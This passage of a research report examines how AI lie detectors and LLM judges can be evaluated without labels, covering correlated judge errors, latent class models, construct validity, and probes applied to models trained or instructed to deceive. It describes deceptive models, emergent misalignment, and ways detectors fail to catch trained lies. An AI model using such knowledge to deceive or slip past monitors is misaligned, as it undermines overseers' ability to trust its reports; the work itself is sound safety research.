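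Because the judges shared errors, a majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than the best single judge (71.8%). A majority vote of judges with the same error rates but independent errors would have been right on about 94%. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if the errors had been independent. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly below the majority vote, probably because it counted shared errors as evidence of accuracy. On another data set, it scored slightly above the majority vote (89.5% against 88.7%).

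Two other explanations seem to account for little of this:

- Some items may simply be harder than others. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items according to how much people disagreed about them, which explained only 7% of the shortfall with three groups and 14% with ten. An item could be easy for people and hard for every model, but that would still be a shared cause of error.
- The majority label may be wrong on ambiguous items, in which case judges that correctly reject it would appear to err together. But the average correlation was 0.44 on RewardBench, a benchmark whose correct answers do not rest on a vote.

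Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for other pairs, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.456. Family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, where the correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt gave about as much information as 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge.

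Correlations of this size matter for latent class models. In the invented example where tests 1 and 2 shared errors, their correlation was 0.25 among the sick and 0.46 among the healthy, enough to distort every estimate. Kohli's judges were not looking for lies, but the judges that Hopkins and colleagues compared also seem to have shared mistakes.

### Allowing for dependence

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* gives an example in which assuming independence leads to the opposite of the best answer. Two of its three judges do worse than chance, but reversing their votes produces an equivalent example in which all three do better than chance. The table shows this version applied to 10,000 lies and 10,000 honest responses, with a plus for each judge that flags the response.

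| Judges 1, 2, 3 | Lies | Honest responses |
|---|---|---|
| + + + | 3,796 | 180 |
| + + − | 2 | 48 |
| + − + | 3,196 | 18 |
| + − − | 202 | 603 |
| − + + | 33 | 2 |
| − + − | 1 | 47 |
| − − + | 428 | 3 |
| − − − | 2,342 | 9,099 |

Suppose judges 1 and 2 flag a response and judge 3 clears it. This pattern occurs for two lies and 48 honest responses, so the probability of a lie is 4%. An evaluator who knew every judge's exact sensitivity and specificity, but assumed the judges' errors were independent, would calculate 97%.

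The evaluator wrongly multiplies the judges' separate rates. Judge 1 catches 72% of lies, judge 2 catches 38% and judge 3 misses 25%, so by that calculation judges 1 and 2 would flag, and judge 3 would clear, about 700 of the 10,000 lies. In fact, judge 3 almost never misses a lie that the other two have caught, so a response that they flag and it clears is almost certainly honest.

The reversal affects only 50 of the 20,000 responses. Across all eight patterns, assuming independence reduces the share of correct verdicts from 86% to 84%.

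The study replaces the assumption with an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets. If Jⱼ is 1 when judge j votes yes and 0 when it votes no, the probability of a pattern of votes within one class is proportional to

exp(Σ hⱼ × Jⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖ × Jⱼ × Jₖ),

where the second sum covers every pair of judges. The number hⱼ sets how readily judge j votes yes, and Wⱼₖ sets how strongly judges j and k tend to vote yes together. If every W is zero, the judges err independently.

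If the W values are the same for both classes, the best verdict is a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the overlap between judges. If they differ, the amount of agreement between judges is also evidence of whether a response is a lie. In an extreme case, every judge flags half of all lies and half of all honest responses, so no judge is useful alone, but the judges tend to vote alike only on lies. With enough judges, an evaluator could then identify lies almost perfectly from how closely the votes agree, while a method that assumes independence could not tell lies from honest responses.

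*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* tested both versions on three tasks with ten judges, fitting the models without labels. The judges decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. The figures are the shares of correct verdicts:

| | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same W in both classes | Ising model, different W in each class |
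|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.820 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Toxicity | 0.694 | 0.780 | 0.792 |
| Summaries | 0.737 | 0.806 | 0.801 |

These are substantial gains. Kohli tested Dawid–Skene and two schemes that used the correct answers to set the weights, and concluded that no weighting scheme could make up for correlated judges. That conclusion now looks too strong as a general claim, because the Ising model with the same W in both classes is also a weighted vote. But the two studies used different tasks, and Kohli did not test an Ising model.

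Whether an Ising model would help evaluators of truth detectors is less clear. The study measured whether the final verdicts were correct, but did not report whether the estimates of each judge's sensitivity and specificity were accurate. The model also needs many judges. With ten, the version with different W values has 111 unknowns and 1,023 free frequencies to estimate them from. With three detectors, it would have more unknowns than free frequencies.

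### What agreement can establish without independence

Evaluators can drop the independence assumption if they settle for listing all the error rates compatible with the results instead of estimating the actual rates. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) shows how to do this by counting.

Suppose one detector classifies ten responses. Before we see its results, there are 286 possible combinations of the number of lies, the number of lies the detector flags and the number of honest responses it clears. If it flags four responses, only 35 combinations remain, because its correct flags and false alarms must add up to four.

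The results from two detectors can show that at least one falls short of a required standard. Suppose the evaluator requires each detector to be right on at least 70% of lies and at least 70% of honest responses. Detector A flags eight of the ten responses, and detector B flags two.

1. Detector B flagged two responses. If these include at least 70% of the lies, there are at most two lies.
2. Detector A cleared two responses. If these include at least 70% of the honest responses, there are at most two honest responses.
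3. That makes four responses at most, but there are ten. At least one detector must be below the standard.

This argument holds for any lie rate and any correlation between the detectors' errors, but it doesn't show which detector has failed. Two detectors can't both meet a standard higher than one minus the difference between the shares they flag. Here that limit is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, or 40%.

Comparing the detectors response by response can reveal more than comparing their totals. If each flags five of ten responses as lies but they never flag the same one, their totals match even though they disagree on every response. At most one of them can then catch more than half of the lies.

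Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, turns this reasoning into an alarm that sounds when no possible set of correct answers would let every judge meet the standard. It gives no false positives as long as correct answers exist. In a demonstration on 25 comparisons between chatbot answers, GPT-4 called far fewer ties than a group of human graders did. Those totals alone showed that the judges could not all meet a standard above about 46%.

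The alarm could have been useful for Cooney and colleagues' trained lies. If half of the responses were lies and each detector flagged 1% of the honest ones, the detectors' balanced accuracies imply that the Apollo probe would flag about 3% of all responses and the chain-of-thought judge about 33%. From those rates, an evaluator without labels could conclude that at least one detector falls short of any standard above 70%.

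But the alarm cannot show that detectors which agree are accurate. Suppose A and B flag the same five responses. Then 36 combinations remain. In one, both detectors catch all five lies, and in another, they miss all five and flag the five honest responses instead. The alarm does not go off, whatever the standard, and adding detectors that give the same results would not change this. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that logical consistency can never reveal that classifiers which agree are wrong. Detectors that all tracked what people generally believe, instead of what the model believes, could easily pass this check.

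### Measuring the correlation between detectors

A probe and a chain-of-thought judge probably come closest to erring independently, because they differ in both input and training. Two judges are likely to be the least independent pair, and two probes with similar training data may be little better. A follow-up-question classifier would be a natural third detector, but it depends on the same model as the probe. It also performed at chance on trained lies, so evaluators would have only two useful tests for those.

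This ranking is a judgement based on how the detectors work. Evaluators could test it using the data sets, model organisms and trained detectors that Cooney and colleagues released. They could run every detector on the same labelled responses and calculate the correlation between each pair's errors, separately for lies and honest responses. With 400 of each, the standard error of a correlation near zero would be about 0.05. They should also correlate the raw scores. If a probe's threshold is so high that it catches only 5% of lies, its errors can correlate weakly with another detector's even when the two detectors' scores are closely related.

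Errors in the labels would make the correlation between detectors' errors look too high. Suppose two detectors are each right on 90% of lies and 90% of honest responses, with independent errors, but 5% of the responses labelled as lies are really honest. Both detectors will usually classify those responses as honest, and the evaluator will count these correct answers as shared mistakes. The apparent correlation among the labelled lies would be 0.25, although the true correlation is zero.

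Strict verification can have the opposite effect. Take the earlier example of a model whose reasoning reveals its belief in 60% of its lies, and a judge that catches 90% of those lies and 10% of the others. Suppose a probe catches 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. If the judge and the probe err independently within each group, their errors will be uncorrelated among the lies that an evaluator can verify from the reasoning, but will have a correlation of 0.31 among all the model's lies.

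Evaluators therefore need some lies whose labels depend on neither the model's reasoning nor its activations. The easiest way to get them is to prompt a model to lie about facts it states correctly under a neutral prompt, though the labels are right only if the prompt to lie does not change what the model believes. A low correlation between the detectors' errors on these lies would be encouraging, but it might not hold for trained lies, since even the detectors' individual accuracies did not carry over from prompted lies to trained ones.

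## Construct validation: what the hidden class stands for

A latent class model divides people into groups that account for the agreement among their test results, but it does not show what the groups represent. Investigators decide what the tests probably have in common and call one group "diseased".

Hui and Walter called their hidden class tuberculosis. The Mantoux and Tine tests both put proteins from the tuberculosis bacterium into the skin. A swelling shows that the immune system has responded to the bacterium before. Most infected people never fall ill, so a positive result is good evidence of infection but weak evidence of active disease.

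The error rates depend heavily on what we name the hidden class. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people are infected and 10 of those have active disease. A skin test is positive for 190 of the infected, including all 10 with active disease, and for 8 of the 800 uninfected.

| | As a test for infection | As a test for active disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 190/200 = 95% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Specificity | 792/800 = 99% | 802/990 = 81% |
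| Positive predictive value | 190/198 = 96% | 10/198 = 5% |

A second skin test would flag mostly the same people as the first. If the hidden class is active disease, the two tests share many false positives, which violates conditional independence. If the class is infection, those results are correct, and the remaining errors could well be independent. A model that assumes independence will therefore tend to produce a class that corresponds to infection, whatever the investigator meant to study. Hui and Walter's comparison with culture-proven patients could not show which condition the class represented, because everyone with active tuberculosis is also infected.

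### A network of predictions

Psychologists rarely have anything like a bacterial culture to compare a test with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed a way to defend an interpretation of a test without one. They use the term "construct" for an attribute that researchers suppose people have and expect test performance to reflect. A theory consists of laws that relate the construct to other constructs and to things that people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl call this system of laws a nomological network and hold that it defines the construct. Researchers have reason to trust a measure when the network's predictions hold.

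They illustrate this with an imaginary test X, whose scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed a psychology exam. That figure needs no interpretation if the only aim is to predict sweating. But someone who says that X measures proneness to anxiety must rule out alternatives, such as academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl add further findings:

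- X has a correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale.
- Average scores are highest in patients with anxiety states, then fall through reactive depression and normal people to psychopathic personalities.
- X has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

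The absence of a correlation matters as much as its presence, and a correlation can even be too high. Churchgoers should score higher than other people on a scale of attitudes to the church, but if the scale separated the two groups perfectly, that would suggest it measured attendance rather than attitudes.

Sometimes the network also gives rough limits on how much of a test's variance the construct explains. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity, so creativity explains at most 84%. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that demands some creativity, a tentative lower limit on creativity's share is 0.60² = 36%.

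People can also come to trust a measure more than the standard that first justified it. They originally trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and fit physical laws better, and nobody now rejects a reading because an object feels cooler. Similarly, researchers stopped treating culture as a gold standard for melioidosis.

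### When a prediction fails

A prediction can fail because of a fault in the test, the theory or the design of the study. Cronbach and Meehl give the hypothetical example of paranoid patients who do not show the signs on the Rorschach inkblot test that the orthodox theory of paranoia predicts. This result would show that the link between test and theory is unreliable, but not whether the test or the theory is at fault.

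Earlier evidence can help to decide whether a failed prediction counts more against the theory or the test. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure of a theory and 60% sure that a new test measures the construct, and treats the two as independent. The prediction will fail if either is wrong and hold otherwise. After a failure, the researcher should be 78% sure of the theory but only 13% sure that the test measures the construct. If the starting figures were reversed, confidence in the theory would fall more.

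Researchers can abuse this flexibility by changing the theory whenever they want to protect a favourite test. To prevent this, Cronbach and Meehl require fresh data for any revised theory or test. They also allow a test's developer to doubt the theory in private, but put the burden of proof on the test when someone wants to use it in practice.

Few researchers seem to do construct validation. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown because psychologists seldom quantify it with a nomological network.

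### Two traits and two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this reasoning into a table. They treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A questionnaire score reflects both the trait the questions concern and habits such as agreeing with whatever the question suggests. To separate the effects of trait and method, investigators measure at least two traits by at least two methods.

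Here is an invented matrix for anxiety and aggression in schoolchildren. Each figure in brackets is a reliability, the correlation of a measure with an equivalent version of itself.

| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Aggression, questionnaire | Anxiety, classmates' ratings | Aggression, classmates' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.80) | | | |
| Aggression, questionnaire | 0.40 | (0.80) | | |
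| Anxiety, classmates' ratings | 0.50 | 0.10 | (0.80) | |
| Aggression, classmates' ratings | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | (0.80) |

Convergent validity means that different methods agree about the same trait. Here that correlation is 0.50 for both traits, which is respectable.

Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits don't correlate too highly. The 0.50 should exceed the correlation between different traits measured by different methods (0.10) and the correlation between different traits measured by the same method (0.40), and in this matrix it exceeds both. Campbell and Fiske also want the traits to show the same pattern of correlations under every method, but that check needs at least three traits.

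Anxiety and aggression correlate at 0.40 when they are measured by the same method and at 0.10 when they are measured by different methods. The difference of 0.30 is the method variance, the share of each score's variance that comes from the method. It matches the 30% I used to generate the matrix, in which scores were 50% trait, 30% method and 20% random error, and the traits had a correlation of 0.20.

 

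If the variance in scores were instead 30% trait and 50% method, the reliabilities would still be 0.80. But measurements of the same trait by the two methods would correlate at only 0.30, while measurements of different traits by the same method would correlate at 0.56. Campbell and Fiske thought failures of this kind were typical.

One of their real examples uses data from Burwen and Campbell, who measured attitudes to fathers, bosses and peers by interview and by a checklist of traits. In the interviews, attitudes to father and boss had a correlation of 0.64, but most of this probably came from the interview method rather than a general attitude to authority. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.08. Even the interview and checklist measures of attitude to the boss were not positively correlated (−0.10).

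Whether something counts as method depends on the investigator's purpose. Campbell and Fiske point out that a tendency to agree with questions can be a nuisance to one tester and what another wants to study. The naming problem therefore applies to methods as well as traits.

### Method variance as a shared error

In a latent class model, method variance appears as conditional dependence. Scores on two questionnaires remain correlated among people with the same level of the trait, because the questionnaires share a method.

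The matrix shows what this does to the estimates. Suppose an investigator has two equivalent anxiety questionnaires and one set of classmates' ratings, and assumes that they share nothing except anxiety. The questionnaires have a correlation of 0.80 with each other and 0.50 with the ratings. The share of a measure's variance that comes from the hidden trait has the same form as the earlier formula for J²:

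r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃.

This gives 0.80 × 0.50/0.50 = 0.80 for each questionnaire and 0.50 × 0.50/0.80 = 0.31 for the ratings, but the true share is 0.50 for all three. As with the tests that shared errors, the estimates are too high for the two questionnaires, which share a method, and too low for the ratings.

With three questionnaires and no ratings, the estimated share would be 0.80 for each, and the hidden trait would be five-eighths anxiety and three-eighths questionnaire habits. More anxiety questionnaires would not expose the mixture, because they would all fit the same hidden trait. A set of aggression questionnaires would help, because their hidden trait would correlate 0.40/0.80 = 0.50 with the first one, although anxiety and aggression themselves correlate only 0.20. If the investigator had good reason to expect a correlation near 0.20, the excess would be evidence that the questionnaire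 method was contributing to it.

This remedy works only if the methods are independent. They might not be if, for example, classmates rate a child partly by what the child says. Campbell and Fiske accept that investigators can perhaps hope only for evidence of relative validity, meaning that measures of a trait share something beyond what their methods share.

### Whether the attribute must exist and cause the scores

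Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, reject the idea that matching a network makes a test valid. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, explains why correlation is not enough to make a test valid. The loudness of thunder is almost perfectly correlated with the brightness of lightning, because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but a device that measures loudness does not measure brightness. Similarly, infection causes the skin reaction and, in some people, active disease. The skin tests are therefore valid for infection, and they help to predict active disease without measuring it.

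Borsboom's main objection to the network view is that psychological theories are too vague to single out one attribute. If intelligence is whatever goes with more general knowledge and less crime, many things besides intelligence fit the description. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that incomplete networks leave constructs vague, but they expected research to reduce the vagueness. Borsboom replies that a network this vague can't supply a construct's whole meaning, so researchers must be referring to something real that the network describes only in part.

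He also objects to applying "valid" to interpretations, as Cronbach and Meehl did when they wrote that one validates only "a principle for making inferences". Suppose a test asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. The interpretation that it measures nothing has excellent support, so it would count as valid even though the test isn't. Borsboom, Cramer, Kievit and two colleagues add an example from chemistry. Chemists once believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston. If validity applied to interpretations, measurements of phlogiston would have counted as valid until the theory collapsed, although phlogiston never existed.

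Defenders of the network view can answer that nobody observes an attribute directly. Researchers learn whether anxiety exists and affects scores by testing predictions, much as Cronbach and Meehl described. Borsboom largely accepts this, since he treats a match between theory and data as useful evidence of validity. Ramminger and Jacobs point out in *Primacy of theory?* that both camps regard validity as a criterion for successful measurement. The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, but the causal account does change what researchers should look for. Borsboom and his co-authors want them to study how the attribute affects the scores rather than collect more correlations with other attributes.

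Laboratory testing offers an example of such a study. McCullough (2017) argues in *When is a Measure of Oxytocin No Such Thing?* that if a researcher adds a known amount of the hormone oxytocin, the change in an assay's reading should match that amount. He thinks some of the most popular assays fail this test, and compares them to expensive random number generators. Psychologists can seldom induce a known amount of anxiety, though they can try to provoke it.

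The causal account is too broad, because it counts a test as valid for anything that causes differences in its scores. Cronbach and Meehl mention mathematics tests on which students often go wrong by misreading the question. Differences in reading ability then cause differences in scores, so the test would be valid for reading as well as mathematics. Borsboom holds that validity does not come in degrees and leaves how well a test measures something to other parts of psychometrics. His position is consistent, but an investigator still needs to know whether anxiety accounts for half of a score or a twentieth. A multitrait–multimethod matrix can help answer that.

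The account fits latent class models well, because they treat the hidden class as a common cause of the test results. If the class is the only cause the tests share, their errors are conditionally independent. But some labels don't correspond to a common cause. Researchers often combine income, education and neighbourhood into an index of socioeconomic status, which Borsboom says is constructed, not measured. A latent class model of those three variables would assume a common cause that may not exist.

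### Whether consequences count

Samuel Messick, by contrast, widened the concept. His 1989 definition, which Borsboom quotes, describes validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the "inferences and actions based on test scores". Evaluating a test would then have to include considering what happens when people act on the results.

Suppose a health authority isolated everyone with a positive skin test. With the earlier example's numbers, 188 of the 198 people isolated would not have active disease. In Messick's view, this counts against the validity of using the test this way. Borsboom would say that the test is valid for infection but the policy is bad. He complains that validity has come to cover scientific, political and ethical questions, and that Messick's theory takes on too much to be workable.

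In Messick's favour, people often take "valid" to mean "fit for use", and a harmful result can reveal a fault in measurement. If a hiring test rejected capable applicants who had recently learned the language, it might be measuring fluency. But Borsboom's account can accommodate this case, because the harm would then be evidence about what the test measures. It seems clearer to ask separately what a test measures and whether anyone should act on the result, as long as people do ask the second question.

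### Classes or degrees

This report has so far assumed that a hidden class exists, but the attribute might instead be a matter of degree. Paul Meehl and colleagues developed taxometric methods to distinguish the two cases, originally to test Meehl's conjecture that vulnerability to schizophrenia is a distinct category, or taxon. Haslam explains in an early review that cluster analysis assumes categories and factor analysis assumes dimensions, whereas taxometrics tests one against the other.

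One procedure, MAXCOV, uses the same covariance formula as the three-test solution. The investigator divides people into slices by their score on one measure and calculates the covariance of two other measures in each slice. If there are two classes, the covariance is π(1 − π) × J₂ × J₃, where π is the proportion of the slice that belongs to the taxon. For tests with J values of 0.75 and 0.55, the covariance is 0.037 where 10% belong, rises to 0.103 where half do, and falls back to 0.037 where 90% do. If the attribute is a continuum, there is usually no such peak.

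Researchers used to judge these curves by eye, but since 2007 they have increasingly compared them with curves from two simulated data sets, one categorical and one dimensional. An index measures which simulation fits better. Values below 0.45 favour dimensions, values above 0.55 favour categories, and values in between are ambiguous. In one set of simulations, averaging the index across several procedures identified the true structure 99.4% of the time.

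*Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) combined 317 findings that used the index. About 76% favoured dimensions, 17% favoured categories and 8% were ambiguous. The average index was 0.40 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.42). None of the 17 areas it covered clearly supported categories, and mental disorders were not significantly more categorical than normal personality. Response styles, which include faking illness, were among the most clearly dimensional.

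The older methods had given very different results. Of 185 findings that did not use the index, 58% favoured categories. For schizotypy, a set of traits related to schizophrenia, 29 of 33 findings that did not use the index favoured a category, compared with one of 11 that did use it.

A few conditions may still be categories. Haslam and colleagues list alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and paedophilia, but the evidence is limited. Most of these results had only one independent replication, and the findings on paedophilia were split four to three.

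The index could miss rare categories if a sample contains too few of their members. Haslam and colleagues doubt that this explains their results, since the average index for mental disorders was almost the same in clinical samples (0.40) as in community samples (0.41). The choice of sample can also create a false category, for example when researchers combine hospital patients with healthy volunteers and leave out everyone in between.

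The general conclusion looks solid for personality, mood and anxiety, where there are many findings. *Dimensional diagnosis can improve theory building and testing in psychopathology research* (Conway, 2026) still relies on it. The conclusion does not extend to infections, where a person either carries the organism or does not.

### What a two-class model does to a continuum

A two-class model will produce two classes even when there are none. Suppose the severity of a condition is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a population. Three tests are each positive with a probability equal to the person's severity, and their results are independent among people with the same severity.

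Each test is positive for half the people, each pair of tests has a covariance of 1/12, and the third central moment, T, is zero. The three-test solution gives a prevalence of 50% and a J of 0.58 for every test. The model reproduces the frequencies of all eight result patterns exactly, although no boundary separates the 50% from the rest.

Now suppose that mild cases are more common, with the number of people falling steadily from severity 0 to severity 1. The tests respond to severity exactly as before, but the estimates change:

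| | Severity spread evenly | Mild cases more common |
|---|---|---|
| Share positive on each test | 50% | 33% |
| Estimated prevalence | 50% | 36% |
| Estimated sensitivity | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Estimated specificity | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Only the mix of people has changed, but sensitivity falls and specificity rises, as in Usher-Smith and colleagues' simulations. The Hui–Walter design would therefore fail here.

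Doctors may still need a yes-or-no answer, and they can set the cut-off at the severity where treatment starts to do more good than harm. Sensitivity and specificity then describe how well a test separates people above that cut-off from those below it. A two-class model instead divides people according to the pattern of agreement among the tests, and its dividing line may not be near the severity at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

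A fourth test of the same kind would give some warning. The best-fitting two-class model would predict that about 173 people in every 1,000 are positive on exactly two of the four tests, when the true figure is 200. With a sample of 1,000, a standard test of fit would have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting the problem. But the misfit would not show that severity is continuous. The investigator could remove it by adding a third class or allowing the tests to share errors, and would then have a well-fitting model of groups that do not exist.

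## What AI truth detectors measure

If several truth detectors agree, a latent class model will sort responses into two groups, and an evaluator will probably call one of the groups "lies". The detectors could instead be responding to something that usually accompanies lying. At least four attributes are plausible rivals to the model's belief:

- What an informed person would say. A detector might flag statements that people would call false, whether or not the model believes them.
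- What the prompt asks for. Models are normally truthful when they do as they are told, so a detector might flag disobedience.
- Departure from factual recall. Lying about a fact differs from simply retrieving it, but so does writing a story.
- The role being played. A model playing a flat-earther makes false statements that fit the character, and a detector might judge them by the character's beliefs.

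### A reporter that simulates a human

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how training could accidentally produce a detector of human opinion. They imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the AI carries out a plan whose forecast people like. Some plans keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and tamper with the camera so that the video looks the same. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor must have computed that someone would tamper with the camera, so in some sense it contains that knowledge.

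The developers therefore add a reporter, which answers questions about what the predictor knows, such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases in which people can be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass:

1. A direct translator finds where the diamond is in the predictor's picture of the world and puts the answer into human terms.
2. A human simulator takes the forecast video and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

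In the training cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers and training does not favour either. They differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the developers most need the reporter. If the training labels contain human mistakes, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues claim only that nothing in this procedure rules out a human simulator, not that training would always produce one.

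A probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false faces the same ambiguity.

### Agreement on the wrong attribute

Several human-simulating detectors would agree with one another, and a latent class model would treat their agreement as accuracy. Suppose 1,000 responses divide as follows (the figures are invented):

| | People would call it false | People would accept it | Total |
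|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 150 | 100 | 250 |
| Honest responses | 150 | 600 | 750 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The 100 lies that people would accept are about facts the model has learned but those people don't know. The 150 honest responses that people would reject are mostly the model's mistakes.

Three detectors each flag 90% of the responses that people would call false and 10% of the rest, and they err independently. A fourth detector tracks belief, flagging 90% of lies and 10% of honest responses whatever people think of them. A two-class model of all four would give:

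| | Estimated Se / Sp | True Se / Sp for lies |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three human-opinion detectors | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.74 |
| The belief detector | 0.50 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.90 |

The evaluator would discard the only good detector. Checking the model's fit would not reveal the mistake. The four detectors are conditionally independent given human opinion, so the model fits perfectly even though its hidden class is human opinion rather than truth.

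In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to build a probe for a model's knowledge without using any labels. They searched the model's activations for a direction that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, as truth requires. Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that many other attributes also meet this requirement. When a prompt mentioned a character's opinion, the method often found that opinion instead of the truth.

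### Correct answers and prescribed answers

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game that separates the correct answer from the one the model is supposed to give. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Some models learned this through rewards, while others were told to deceive rivals. The model answers with a letter, and the code that assigns a letter to each value changes on every trial, so the letter alone does not reveal the bit.

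Jayabahu then trained two sets of probes to read the bit from the activations just before the model answered, one on ally trials only and the other on both ally and rival trials. On ally trials, the correct answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer therefore have identical training labels on these trials. On rival trials, the two answers are always opposite, so an ally-only probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to one.

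| Model | Rivals given a false answer | AUROC for truth on rival trials: ally-only probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-8B, rewarded, but gives all rivals the same answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |

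The mixed probe recovered the truth perfectly from the same activations, so the ally-only probe's AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The ally-only probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer was 0.994. Reversing this probe would correct it for rivals but make it wrong for allies. The last row shows that identical labels leave a probe's behaviour on rival trials undetermined, so it need not follow the prescribed answer.

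Good performance on honest cases doesn't establish what a detector measures either. For one prompt, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that prompt's ally trials with a probe trained on ally trials from a different prompt. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second had an AUROC of 0.986.

The mixed probes were trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled trials in which the model was supposed to deceive, and an evaluator may have neither advantage. The probes may also have been detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt, which would not be a belief in any interesting sense. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers. A mixed probe still reached 1.000 in the deeper layers of one model, though no model in that version deceived rivals reliably. The rewarded Gemma model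 may not have used the information the probe detected, since pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction made at most two of 1,000 false answers truthful.

### The role being played

For *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, researchers had three models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They first paired each character's false answers with true answers that the model gave as an ordinary assistant. Most probes separated the two well, but a probe could do so just by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

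| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Simple facts, plus answers that conflict with instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The third probe was probably stable because the prompt revealed nothing in its training data. The fourth probe is the researchers' own. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the three tests of rival attributes described earlier, but its AUROC with the same character prompt was 0.171. The researchers conclude that there are probably more rival attributes to find.

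The researchers define lying by what the default assistant believes, so a false statement made in character counts as a lie in these scores. If they counted the character's beliefs as the model's, this probe's score would change from 0.328, which is worse than chance, to 0.672, which is better than chance.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) looked for signs that a model adopts its character's beliefs. The researchers used a truth probe to score claims that are false today but that a historical figure such as Darwin would have accepted. On the probe's scale, 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. Training Llama on a character's answers raised the score by only 0.05, although the trained model took on the character's identity about 98% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised it by 0.12. Emergent misalignment,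 in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful, raised the score of false claims about historical evils by 0.28.

They also inserted false claims into the model's own replies and then challenged those claims. The model defended the claim 14% of the time after ordinary character training and 62% after the intensive form. The misaligned model defended it 56% of the time. Ordinary role play looks shallow on both this test and the probe, but the two measures rank the intensively trained and misaligned models differently.

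Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and one of their results supports this worry. The historical claims scored 0.43 after ordinary character training, which implies a score of about 0.38 before it. A probe that tracked only present-day truth should have scored these claims near 0, so theirs may also respond to how plausible or familiar a claim is.

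*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A belief probe flagged a lying model 100% of the time and a "fanatic" model, which apparently believed what it said, 0% of the time. The title describes the second result as a miss, and it may be one for safety, but a lie detector should not flag a sincere believer. The results support the probe only if the fanatic really did believe what it said.

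### Whether deception is one attribute

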